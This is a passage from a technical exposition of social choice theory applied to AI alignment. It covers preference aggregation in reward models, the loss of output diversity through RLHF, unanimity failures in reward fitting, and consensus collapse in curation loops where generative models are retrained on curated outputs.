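So far the target is a reward function. The developer then uses it to train the model, whose *policy* is the probability π(y) that it gives to each output y. The policy's expected reward is

π(y₁) r(y₁) + π(y₂) r(y₂) + … + π(yₖ) r(yₖ)

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its outputs' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy always produces it, and if several tie, any mixture of them is equally good. For the same reason, no lottery can beat the best single option under Harsanyi's weighted sum.

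A policy that maximises expected reward always produces the response with the highest reward, however small its lead. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of annotators and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model gives the first a slightly higher reward, so the policy never produces the second.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, which is called the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

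KL(π ‖ base) = sum over y of π(y) · ln(π(y) / base(y))

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The developer now maximises the expected reward minus (1/β) · KL(π ‖ base), where a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The solution is

π*(y) = base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes (1/β) · (ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). Since Z does not depend on π, the best the developer can do is to make the remaining divergence zero by choosing π = π*.

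Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one output and 40% the other. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of the majority's output by 1.5. The table shows how often the trained model produces that output, depending on how often the base model did.

| β | Base model: 50% | Base model: 10% | Base model: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 99% |
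| 10 | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |

When the base model gives both outputs equal probability and β = 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 10, it almost never produces the minority's output, although 40% of people prefer it. The policy is stable in that a small enough change in the rewards changes it only slightly, but the larger β is, the smaller that change must be. If the share of people who prefer an output rises from 49% to 51%, the output's probability rises from 40% to 60% at β = 10 and from 2% to 98% at β = 100.

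Optimisation amplifies whichever output has the highest reward. People often describe this as amplifying the majority, which is accurate with two outputs but not always with more. In the four-option example with an even base, β = 10 gives about 90% to C, which is nobody's favourite, and about 10% to A. B, the favourite of two people out of five, falls to about 0.02%.

### Preference collapse and a proposed remedy

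A weak penalty is one cause of lost diversity. Xiao and colleagues focus on another, the base model. As the table shows, an uneven base model distorts the result even when β = 1 and the reward model represents the annotators perfectly. If the base model gives an output zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*, the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences.

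They looked for this imbalance in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of responses to the same prompts. The base model very often gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model was more evenly divided. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer texts are usually less probable. This makes the measurement hard to interpret as evidence about opinions, because a base model can give a tiny probability to one exact text and still often express the same view in other words.

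Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The developer maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the solution is a policy proportional to exp(r(y)). The KL penalty would give the same policy with β = 1 and a base model that assigned every output equal probability. They prove that no other bonus that depends only on an output's probability gives this policy, apart from terms that do not affect the solution. They want to use the bonus only for prompts without a single correct answer, because if 40% of annotators get a fact wrong, the model should not repeat their mistake 40% of the time.

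The first version failed in practice because most possible strings of text are meaningless and the bonus encouraged the model to produce them. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is low for fluent text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. The researchers then limited the bonus to outputs that the base model already considers reasonably likely and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the measured gap between the models' preferences within pairs of responses and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% on OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68).

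These results show better agreement with the reward model, but not necessarily better agreement with people or more variety. In the same comparison on Llama-2-7B, entropy, which Xiao and colleagues report as a measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the responses became more than twice as long.

The five-stakeholder example shows a further limit of matching. With only A and B available, matching gives the 60/40 split, but with all four options it gives C 39%, A 31%, B 17% and D 13%. This policy is diverse but not Pareto efficient, because everyone would be better off if the model produced C whenever it now produces D. It also gives B less than half the weight B would get if one stakeholder's favourite were drawn at random. Matching preserves the fitted rewards, including any effects of aggregating people's preferences by Borda count.

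### How much diversity aligned models have lost

Recent measurements leave little doubt that post-training narrows what models produce. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B on open-ended prompts. The base version gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers, but another model scored the aligned version 5.95 times higher on quality. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from both the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, then grouped answers with similar wording. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 for the base version to 3.58 for the aligned one. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions with the aligned version, up from 1% with the base version.

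Neither comparison shows which part of the training is responsible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly published Olmo 3 models through three stages in turn: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model; and reinforcement learning. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

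| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The biggest loss of diversity came before any preference training, when Think learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's first checkpoint and recovered some diversity after training on examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. One possible reason is that every correct solution to a task with a checkable answer earns the same reward, so many different outputs can receive the highest reward.

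These findings suggest that pooling human preferences does not cause all of the uniformity in aligned models. They do not show that pooling is harmless, because the study did not vary how much annotators disagreed. Its reinforcement learning for Think and Instruct also used automatically checkable rewards, and other language models judged some of its preference pairs.

Some of the lost variety was also undesirable because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The losses were especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, where Think's diversity fell by 78%. Its answers still contradicted one another, but the researchers could not tell whether they expressed different viewpoints or were incoherent.

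How large the loss of diversity appears depends on how researchers measure it. On a story-writing task, Think used a more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that the effect depends on which aspect of diversity is tested and how.

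### When everyone agrees and the reward disagrees

The Borda result assumed that each output could have any reward. Under that assumption, the fit always respects a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers C to D, then C beats every other competitor at least as often as D does, so C has the higher score. But a reward model has to score outputs that no annotator has seen, so it computes each reward from the output's features, and the rewards can't be set independently.

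Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can then fail. They studied rewards that are weighted sums of features. In a simplified version of their construction, output a has the features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). 60% of the annotators add the two features, so they rank a over b over c. The other 40% want as little as possible of the first feature and do not care about the second, so they rank c over b over a.

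The best Bradley–Terry fit gives a, b and c rewards of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0, which is 0.27 times the first feature. The second feature gets no weight, even though 60% of annotators like it and nobody minds it. If we add a close copy of each output, and the copy of c has the features (−0.001, 0.002), everyone prefers this copy to c, the majority because its total is higher and the minority because it has less of the first feature. But the new comparisons hardly change the weights, so the copy gets a lower reward than c. Ranking these two outputs wrongly barely worsens the fit because they are so similar, and the disputes over a, b and c determine the weights.

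The theorem covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Ge and colleagues also show that for these linear rewards, no rule based only on which option each majority prefers can always satisfy unanimity. They construct a rule that does, called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which also matches the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can express that ranking. Unlike the usual methods, it does not minimise a loss.

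Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether developers could keep that practice and fix the problem another way. They prove that a more flexible reward can still violate unanimity, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters.

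Changing the data is more promising. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, the fit depends mostly on comparisons that are common or that involve very different outputs. Under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the space of features and each involves an equally large difference. Real datasets are far from meeting these conditions, and the majority's ranking can lose even when they are met.

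These theorems don't establish how often unanimity fails in practice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that large groups of annotators seldom agree completely, but they regard unanimity as the least that a rule should respect. Unanimity matters more when a developer judges outputs by a few written principles and treats each principle as a voter. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a response could then receive a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

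### Richer features and hidden disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that describing outputs in more detail can replace the errors caused by restricted rewards with another kind of error. A reward model first turns each output into a *representation*, a list of numbers, and then scores that list, so two outputs with the same representation must get the same reward. A richer representation lets the model tell them apart, but it also exposes disagreements that no single score can express.

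In one example, annotators compare three outputs. Two thirds prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first, forming a Condorcet cycle. To match any one of these proportions, the preferred output's reward must exceed the other's by ln 2. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 3 ln 2, but for any three rewards they add up to zero, so a single reward model can't match all three proportions.

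Dong and colleagues show that the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above that of a perfect predictor of people's choices, splits exactly into two parts:

avoidable loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

*Embedding loss* comes from treating different outputs as the same. *Agreement cost* comes from comparisons that remain visible but that no single reward function can reproduce. Suppose the representation cannot distinguish the first output from the third. The second output then beats this merged pair half the time on average, so equal rewards fit everything that remains visible, and all the loss is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three outputs, the cycle becomes visible and the embedding loss is zero. By symmetry, the best rewards are still equal, so the predictions and the total loss stay the same, but the loss is now all agreement cost.

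Dong and colleagues prove that, in general, as the representation becomes richer, a lower bound on the first part of the loss falls and a lower bound on the second rises. In their tests on artificial data and on three real collections of preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also find the same trade-off for DPO and show that training the representation and the reward together does not guarantee finding the best level.

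The practical advice to choose a middling representation depends on limits in the scoring function, the data or the training. A richer representation that contains all the information in a simpler one can reproduce any reward function based on the simpler one, so with unlimited data and a completely flexible scoring function, the best possible loss cannot increase as the representation gets richer. A low loss is also not evidence of fairness, because merging two outputs can remove a conflict from the calculation while the people still disagree.

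### Where pooling works

The usual method is defensible when annotators share a standard. If they all consider correct code better than broken code and each makes occasional mistakes, pooling their comparisons cancels many of the mistakes. The Borda ranking then agrees with the shared ranking, and an optimised model loses only outputs that nobody wanted. Halpern and colleagues accept that reward models have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the stories became more alike, but an automated judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

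However, annotators may agree with one another because they are similar, so their agreement does not guarantee agreement among users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises an implicit combination of their preferences instead of society's.

Pooled comparisons also cannot show whether the assumption of a shared standard holds. Suppose A beats B in 60% of the comparisons made by five people. All five might find the two nearly equal and each pick A 60% of the time, in which case a model that always produces A harms nobody much. Or three might always pick A and two always pick B, in which case the same model gives those two nothing they value. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases because the pooled percentages are the same. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison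 per person cannot distinguish such cases, but that two per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to reveal which kinds of people are in the group and how common each kind is.

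## Two curators who agree: consensus collapse

So far we have followed a model through one course of training, but developers retrain their models repeatedly, partly on earlier models' outputs that people liked and shared. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The JourneyDB dataset collects the pictures that users chose to enlarge, and developers can train new models on it. A slight preference can have a large effect because each round of retraining applies it again.

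In its strictest sense, "consensual" means that the curators share a first choice. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati et al.) calls this case a "consensus trap" because the model ends up producing only what the curators like best.

### The curation loop

The game has two curators. The Owner is the company that develops the model, and the Public is its users, whom the analysis treats as a single agent. Each has a reward function that never changes. A cycle has four steps:

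1. The Owner draws a pool of K outputs from the current model and picks one by the Bradley–Terry formula, so an output with a higher reward is more likely to win. The Owner repeats this to build up a training set.
2. The developer trains the next model on the Owner's picks.
3. The Public draws pools from the new model's outputs and picks from them in the same way, using its own reward function. In real life these picks are upvotes, shares and other signs of interest.
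4. The Public's picks join the dataset, and the next cycle begins.

For simplicity, Falahati and colleagues assume that training is perfect, so the next model exactly reproduces the distribution of the Owner's picks. They also assume that curated outputs accumulate until the original human data is a negligible part of the dataset.

Read literally, the first assumption leaves the Public's picks out of the next model. The example below follows the four steps and applies both curators' picks in every cycle. When the two curators agree, omitting one curator's picks only slows the process.

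### How one pick changes the odds

Let p(x) be the share of the model's outputs that are x. For x to be the pick, it has to fill one of the K places in the pool and then win. Each place holds x with probability p(x), so after the pick

new share of x = p(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average over random pools of K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r(y)) over the other K − 1 outputs)

H is the *Bradley–Terry weight*. An output with a weight above 1 becomes more common, and one with a weight below 1 becomes rarer. H is always less than K, because even an unbeatable output can win only the pools it appears in. Small pools therefore limit how fast a favourite can spread.

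For large pools the formula becomes simpler. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by K, the denominator is the average of exp(r) in the pool, which approaches the average over all the model's outputs:

H(x) → exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

In their later paper on several reward functions, Falahati and colleagues show that, for outputs close to the best, the error in this approximation shrinks at least as fast as √(log K / K).

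Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, and both curators give the better one a reward that is higher by ln 4, so each picks it 80% of the time from a pool of two that contains both. At first the model produces the better output 10% of the time. When the better output is in a pool of two, the other place holds a copy of it 10% of the time, and the fraction is 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1. The other 90% of the time, that place holds the worse output, and the fraction is 2 × 4 / (4 + 1) = 1.6. H is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.54, and the Owner's picks raise the better output's share from 10% to 15.4%. The Public then picks from the new model's outputs and raises the share further.

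| Cycle | Share after the Owner picks | Share after the Public picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 23% |
| 2 | 34% | 47% |
| 3 | 62% | 76% |
| 4 | 87% | 94% |

After six cycles, the better output's share is 99.8%. Once the worse output is rare, it is almost always compared with the better one, so each pick cuts its share to about 40% of its previous value, and each full cycle cuts it to about 16%.

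Larger pools speed this up. In the limit of large pools, each pick multiplies the better output's odds by 4, so one cycle of two picks raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

### What survives

Theorem 1 of *The Alignment Game* covers any number of outputs. Let A* be the set of outputs with the highest reward, and suppose it is the same set for both curators. Then for any distance η above zero there are positive constants C and c such that, after t cycles,

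share of outputs further than η from A* ≤ C · exp(−ct)

In the limit, the model produces only outputs in A*, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

This happens because outputs with equal rewards have equal weights, so picking never changes their proportions relative to each other. Every other output has a lower weight and becomes rarer relative to the best ones each time. If a model starts with 30% x, 10% y and 60% other outputs, and x and y tie for best, it ends with 75% x and 25% y. The curators only need to agree on which outputs are best. If the Owner ranks another output second and the Public ranks it last, it still disappears.

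The loop collapses to a single output (Corollary 2) only if one output is uniquely best. If a task has several correct answers that tie for best, the loop removes the incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

However, a tiny change in tied rewards can turn a lasting 75/25 split into 100% of either output. If x's reward is higher than y's by just 0.01, each pick from a very large pool multiplies the odds of x over y by exp(0.01), or about 1.01. After 461 picks, those odds are 100 times what they were at first, and x eventually replaces y. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that a loop without any outside data is unstable in this sense.

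Ties also affect whether the target is stable, meaning independent of the starting model. If there is a single best output, every model that can produce it converges to the same result. When several outputs tie for best, the starting model's probabilities for them determine their final proportions.

### One curator acting alone

Two curators with the same reward function act like one curator who picks twice as often, so most of this theorem was already known. Ferbach and colleagues had proved that a loop with one curator converges to the initial distribution restricted to the best outputs. They also found how quickly the average reward rises. With each pick, the average of exp(r) grows by at least

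((K − 1) / K) · (variance of exp(r)) / (highest value of exp(r))

Average reward rises faster when the outputs' rewards differ more. As high-reward outputs replace the rest, the differences shrink and the average rises more slowly, until every remaining output has the same reward.

They connect this process to reinforcement learning from human feedback. With very large pools, t picks turn the initial distribution into one proportional to p(x) · exp(t · r(x)). This is the solution from the previous section for a model trained once with a KL penalty, with the penalty multiplied by 1/t. Ten picks therefore have the same effect as training once with a penalty weight of 1/10, although the developer never computes a reward and only trains each model to imitate what people picked. When a developer trains once, the penalty weight is fixed, but in the loop the equivalent penalty keeps getting weaker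 as the cycles continue.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated curator kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was an image classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed a plane, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds.

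### Mixing in real data

Real datasets will probably go on containing some human-made material. Suppose that a fraction α of each round's training data comes from a fixed *reference* source, such as the original photographs, and the rest from curated outputs. Then

next p(x) = α · reference(x) + (1 − α) · p(x) · H(x)

This example uses the two outputs from before, with one curator, pools of two, and a reference source in which the better output makes up 10%. The following results come from solving for the share that stays the same from one round to the next.

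| Reference data in each round | Long-run share of the better output |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 12% |

Even a little reference data prevents complete collapse, because it puts the worse output back as fast as the curator removes it. But keeping the model close to the reference takes a lot of reference data.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference when the reference share α is greater than 1 − 1/K, where K is the pool size. Zhao and colleagues prove that under the same condition the model converges to one distribution from any starting point. The reference share must therefore exceed 50% for pools of two and 75% for Midjourney's pools of four.

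This threshold may reflect the method of proof more than the loop itself. In the two-output example, the process settles at any positive reference share. The threshold, 1 − 1/K, approaches 100% as pools grow, yet Zhao and colleagues also prove convergence for infinitely large pools with any positive share, provided that the initial model sometimes produces a best output and some technical conditions hold. They leave open what happens below the threshold in finite pools.

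On CIFAR-10, when two thirds of the training data was real photographs, Ferbach and colleagues found that the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Theorem 1 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the original data becomes negligible. It doesn't cover a developer who adds enough fresh human data each round, but somebody has to choose that data, and the choice helps determine the target.

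### Raters who vary, mislead or interact

Real curators are inconsistent and differ from one another, so Zhao and colleagues add random variation to the rewards. If the variation is the same for every output, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest reward. If it differs between outputs and the pools are very large, the loop converges to the output with the highest average of exp(r).

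This average favours outputs that some people like strongly. If everyone gives one output a reward of 1, its average is exp(1), about 2.7. If half of people give another output 2 and the rest give it 0, its average is (exp(2) + exp(0)) / 2, about 4.2, so the divisive output wins even though both have a mean reward of 1. The Borda count in the previous section tended to favour outputs that nobody disliked much.

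However, the model draws the variation separately for each output in a pool, as though a different person had scored each one. It therefore cannot represent two camps with opposite favourites, where people who like one output dislike the other.

Some curators may also be dishonest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a loop in which a fraction of the picks come from people working for a rival company. The model still improves by the honest users' standard if the false rewards are positively correlated with the true ones. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the average reward may fluctuate or fall.

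The better output can still take over when some curators' preferences are negatively correlated with the others'. Suppose that 20% of the curators in the two-output example have exactly the opposite preferences. The better output then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the mixed pairs instead of 80%, so it still takes over, but more slowly. If 60% of the curators have the opposite preferences, it wins only 44%, and the worse output takes over.

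In Wei and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, corrupting a carefully chosen 20% of the preference comparisons led the model to produce mainly the classes that users liked least, while corrupting a random 20% did less harm. Adding real photographs pulled the model towards the mix of classes in the photographs, which the users didn't want either.

Honest curation can also reduce alignment when models learn from one another. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train partly on each other's outputs and may serve users with different tastes. For an isolated model, more human curation always improves long-run alignment with its users. With two models, curating the first also changes the data that the second learns from, and the second's outputs then become training data for the first. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which this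 feedback outweighs the direct benefit, so that more curation leaves a model less aligned with its own users. Agreement between a model's Owner and Public may therefore not determine the outcome if the model also trains on data that other people have curated.

### When preferences follow the model

Falahati and colleagues list fixed preferences as a limitation of their analysis. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that after each round, users' preferences move part of the way towards the features of the model's latest outputs. As evidence that this happens, the paper cites a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topics they were writing about.

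Suppose a model produces A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, and users score A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. If these preferences stay fixed and the pools are very large, B overtakes A after 15 picks and eventually replaces it. Suppose instead that the scores move halfway towards the model's output mix after each round. The first pick lowers A's share only to 94%, so A's score rises to 0.67 and B's falls to 0.33. Users therefore favour A from the second round onwards, and A takes over.

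Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any output can be a final state of this kind, in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it. If outputs differ in their features, any output with a large enough initial advantage will win, which they call "winner lock-in". Everyone then agrees that the winner is best, but the loop partly produced their agreement, so it cannot justify the loop.

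Their experiments are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. When users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, most outputs became cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so more than 80% of the original preference remained at the end, and fixed preferences would have produced much the same result.

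Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users settle into one state that does not depend on where they began. The condition is extremely strict because it covers the worst case. At the sharpness of choice in their experiments, curated data must make up less than one part in ten billion of the total. In practice, 90% reference data was enough to keep the ten classes nearly equal from both starting points.

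They also show that the composition of the reference data can matter more than its quantity. They wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. With 50% reference data spread evenly over all ten classes, all four had fallen below 8% after 20 rounds, but all four stayed above it with only 33% reference data chosen to favour them. The method requires someone to decide in advance which classes to protect, and people may disagree about that as much as about the outputs.

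### Why efficiency favours collapse

Social choice theory gives little reason to consider consensus collapse a flaw in the aggregation rule. If both curators rank x above everything else, any target that sometimes produces y, such as a mixture of 90% x and 10% y, is Pareto inefficient, because replacing every y with x would raise both curators' expected reward. A rule that kept y in the target would have to overrule a unanimous preference, which very few people would call fair.

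The loop also does well on other criteria in this case. Swapping the Owner and the Public changes nothing, and neither can gain by misreporting, since both already get what they like best. The loop also doesn't remove anything that only one of them had as a favourite, so there was no diversity to lose under the first section's definition of "diverse".

How much collapse matters also depends on what counts as one decision. The Alignment Game has outputs but no prompts, so if the theorem is applied to a whole chatbot, collapse means a single reply to everything, which would be useless. It makes more sense to apply the theorem to each prompt separately, so that collapse means the same question always gets the same answer. People want that when they ask an arithmetic question, but not when they ask for a poem.

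Falahati and colleagues conclude that some disagreement between curators may be necessary to keep the range of outputs healthy, but this does not follow from the theorem. If the lost outputs were worse for everyone, there would be no reason to keep them. Losing them is a problem only if they had some value that the rewards left out. Anyone who objects to collapse therefore has to show that the rewards do not capture everything people care about.

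The two reward functions may leave out disagreement within the Public. When the options are A, B and C, the five stakeholders' pooled comparisons give A the highest reward. If the Owner also likes A best, the two curators agree perfectly, the model ends up producing only A, and two of the five people get nothing they value. The efficiency argument applies to the two reward functions, and it extends to the people behind them only if those functions represent each person's interests.

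Rewards are also imperfect measures of what people want. Ferbach and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with a second reward, the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so a reward that looks like a neutral measure of image quality made the proportions of the ten classes drift further and further apart. Falahati and colleagues relate such failures to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

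Repetition amplifies small measurement errors. Suppose x is slightly better than y, but the reward function rates y higher by 0.1. If the model produces each half the time, a single pick from a pool of two raises y's share only from 50% to 51.25%. After enough picks, y replaces x entirely. Agreement between the curators doesn't prevent this if both make the same mistake, which is likely when the Owner learns its rewards from the Public's clicks.

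Finally, people may change their minds after an option has disappeared. In the two-output example, the worse output makes up less than one in ten trillion outputs after 20 cycles. The formula never brings its share to exactly zero, so in theory it could recover if preferences reversed, but in practice it would never appear in a pool for anyone to pick. Reference data protects against this by continually supplying outputs that nobody currently prefers, although these are all wasted under the current rewards.

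### The value of having a choice

Variety can also be valuable when the rewards are accurate and preferences are stable. The economist David Kreps studied this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), where he considered people who choose a menu first and an item from it later. A person booking a table may prefer a restaurant that serves steak and fish to one that serves only steak, even if they will probably order steak, because they do not yet know what they will want that night.

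Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumed that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after other items join it. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if they were unsure of their future tastes. The value of a menu is then

value of menu = sum over possible tastes of the utility of the best item on the menu for that taste

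where the utilities already take account of how likely each taste is. A ranking of single items does not determine this value, because it contains no information about which items suit different tastes and so complement each other.

Suppose the Owner and the Public both want A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, depending on their mood. The right output is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. A is therefore worth 6 on average and B 4, so both curators prefer A to B. A single reward function fitted to their pooled choices also ranks A first, and a loop that uses these rewards ends with 100% A.

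Suppose each person sees four outputs and uses the one that suits them. The collapsed model gives them four copies of A, worth 6 on average. A mixed model that produces A and B equally often has a 15/16 chance of including the output a person wants, so its pool of four is worth about 9.4. Both curators would prefer the mixed model, so the collapsed model is inefficient when judged by pools rather than single outputs.

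The problem comes from summarising the curators' preferences with one score per output. If each pick depended on the curator's mood at the time, no fixed reward function would describe the picks and Theorem 1 would not apply. The developer could instead ask people to compare whole sets of outputs, which would let them express a preference for variety directly. But there are far more sets than single outputs, so learning what people want would take many more comparisons.

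## Two curators who partly agree: the lowest common denominator

The Owner and the Public may each have several favourites and share only some of them. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, x, y and z. The Owner likes x and y equally and z less, while the Public likes y and z equally and x less. Only y is a favourite of both.

Theorem 3 of *The Alignment Game* shows that if the two curators' sets of best outputs overlap without being identical, only the overlap survives the curation loop. The bound from Theorem 1 applies with the overlap in place of A*, so all other outputs disappear exponentially fast and those in the overlap keep their original relative proportions.

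An output in the overlap has the highest possible weight whichever curator is picking. Any other output has a lower weight with at least one curator, so it becomes rarer relative to the overlap in every cycle. Suppose each curator's favourites have a reward ln 4 higher than other outputs, pools are very large, and y starts at 10% while x and z have 45% each. The ratio of x to y stays the same when the Owner picks, but falls to a quarter when the Public picks. The opposite happens to z. The share of y rises to 31% after one cycle, 64% after two, 88% after three and 97% after four.

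This result holds only if both curators' picks shape the next model. If the developer trained only on the Owner's picks, x would survive alongside y, because the Owner likes them equally. When the curators agreed completely, leaving out the Public's picks only slowed the loop, but here it changes which outputs survive.

Falahati and colleagues call partial agreement the most realistic of their cases, but the theorem depends on exact ties. If the curators' sets of favourite outputs differ but overlap, at least one curator must like two outputs exactly equally. If the Owner liked x 0.01 more than y, the curators would no longer share a favourite and the theorem would not apply. Learned reward scores rarely tie, but ties arise naturally when a curator applies a pass-or-fail test, such as whether an answer is legal. If both curators apply such tests, the theorem means that only outputs that pass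 both survive.

The experiments were designed with ties, meaning that a curator gave several outputs the same reward. In one, the outputs were points on a plane, and each curator gave the top reward to every point inside a circle. The two circles overlapped across about 14% of each circle's area, and the points gathered in the overlap. In another, the language model GPT-2 generated short texts for curators who preferred different lengths, and the average length settled at around three or four words, near the range both curators accepted. The average is weak evidence that other lengths disappeared, because a mix of three-word and five-word texts can also average four words.

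### Two kinds of lowest common denominator

Falahati and colleagues call this outcome a "lowest common denominator" and want designers to treat it as "a failure state of the mechanism, not an acceptable compromise". But in Theorem 3 the Owner and the Public each like y as much as anything the model could produce, so neither settled for something mediocre, although the label suggests that both did. The target is consensual in the strictest sense, a shared first choice. It is also Pareto efficient, as it was when the curators agreed completely.

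The loop does remove variety. Although x and z were each among one curator's favourites, neither keeps any weight, so the target is not diverse. As with consensus collapse, this is a loss only by a standard that neither reward function includes.

The phrase "lowest common denominator" fits option C in the five-stakeholder example much better. Each of the five values C at 4 and their own favourite at 10, but nobody's favourite is tolerable to everyone. Theorem 3 does not apply to this group because the two sides share no first choice. The group would arrive at C under a rule that lets people reject options.

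### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

Vetoes first appear in social choice theory as an unwelcome result. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, proved that relaxing Arrow's demand that the group's ties be transitive leads to vetoes. The group may then rank X level with Y and Y level with Z while ranking X above Z. Gibbard wrote the paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught in 1968–69 (Weymark, 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper*).

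Suppose a rule handles every profile, respects unanimity, satisfies independence and compares every pair of options, and its strict preferences are transitive. With at least three options, there is then a group of people, the *oligarchy*, with two powers:

- If all its members prefer x to y, the target ranks x above y, whatever anyone else wants.
- If even one member prefers x to y, the target cannot rank y above x.

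A dictator is an oligarchy of one, so Arrow's ban on dictators requires only that the oligarchy have at least two members. Gibbard called the system a "liberum veto oligarchy" and considered it vastly unsatisfactory. The phrase recalls the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to defeat a bill.

For the proof, assume that nobody's ranking has ties, and call a group *decisive* if the target ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do. Everyone together is decisive, by unanimity. If two groups G and H are both decisive, the people who belong to both are decisive too. To see why, suppose that people rank three options as follows:

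- Members of both groups rank X over Y over Z
- Members of G only rank Z over X over Y
- Members of H only rank Y over Z over X
- Everyone else ranks Z over Y over X

Everyone in G prefers X to Y and everyone in H prefers Y to Z, so the target ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. But only the people in both groups prefer X to Z. The groups must overlap, because otherwise the target would overrule a unanimous preference. On this pair, the target follows the people in both groups against everyone else.

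Their power extends to other pairs. If everyone ranks another option W below Z, the target puts Z above W. It already puts X above Z, so it also puts X above W, however the others rank X and W. Similar steps extend their power to every pair.

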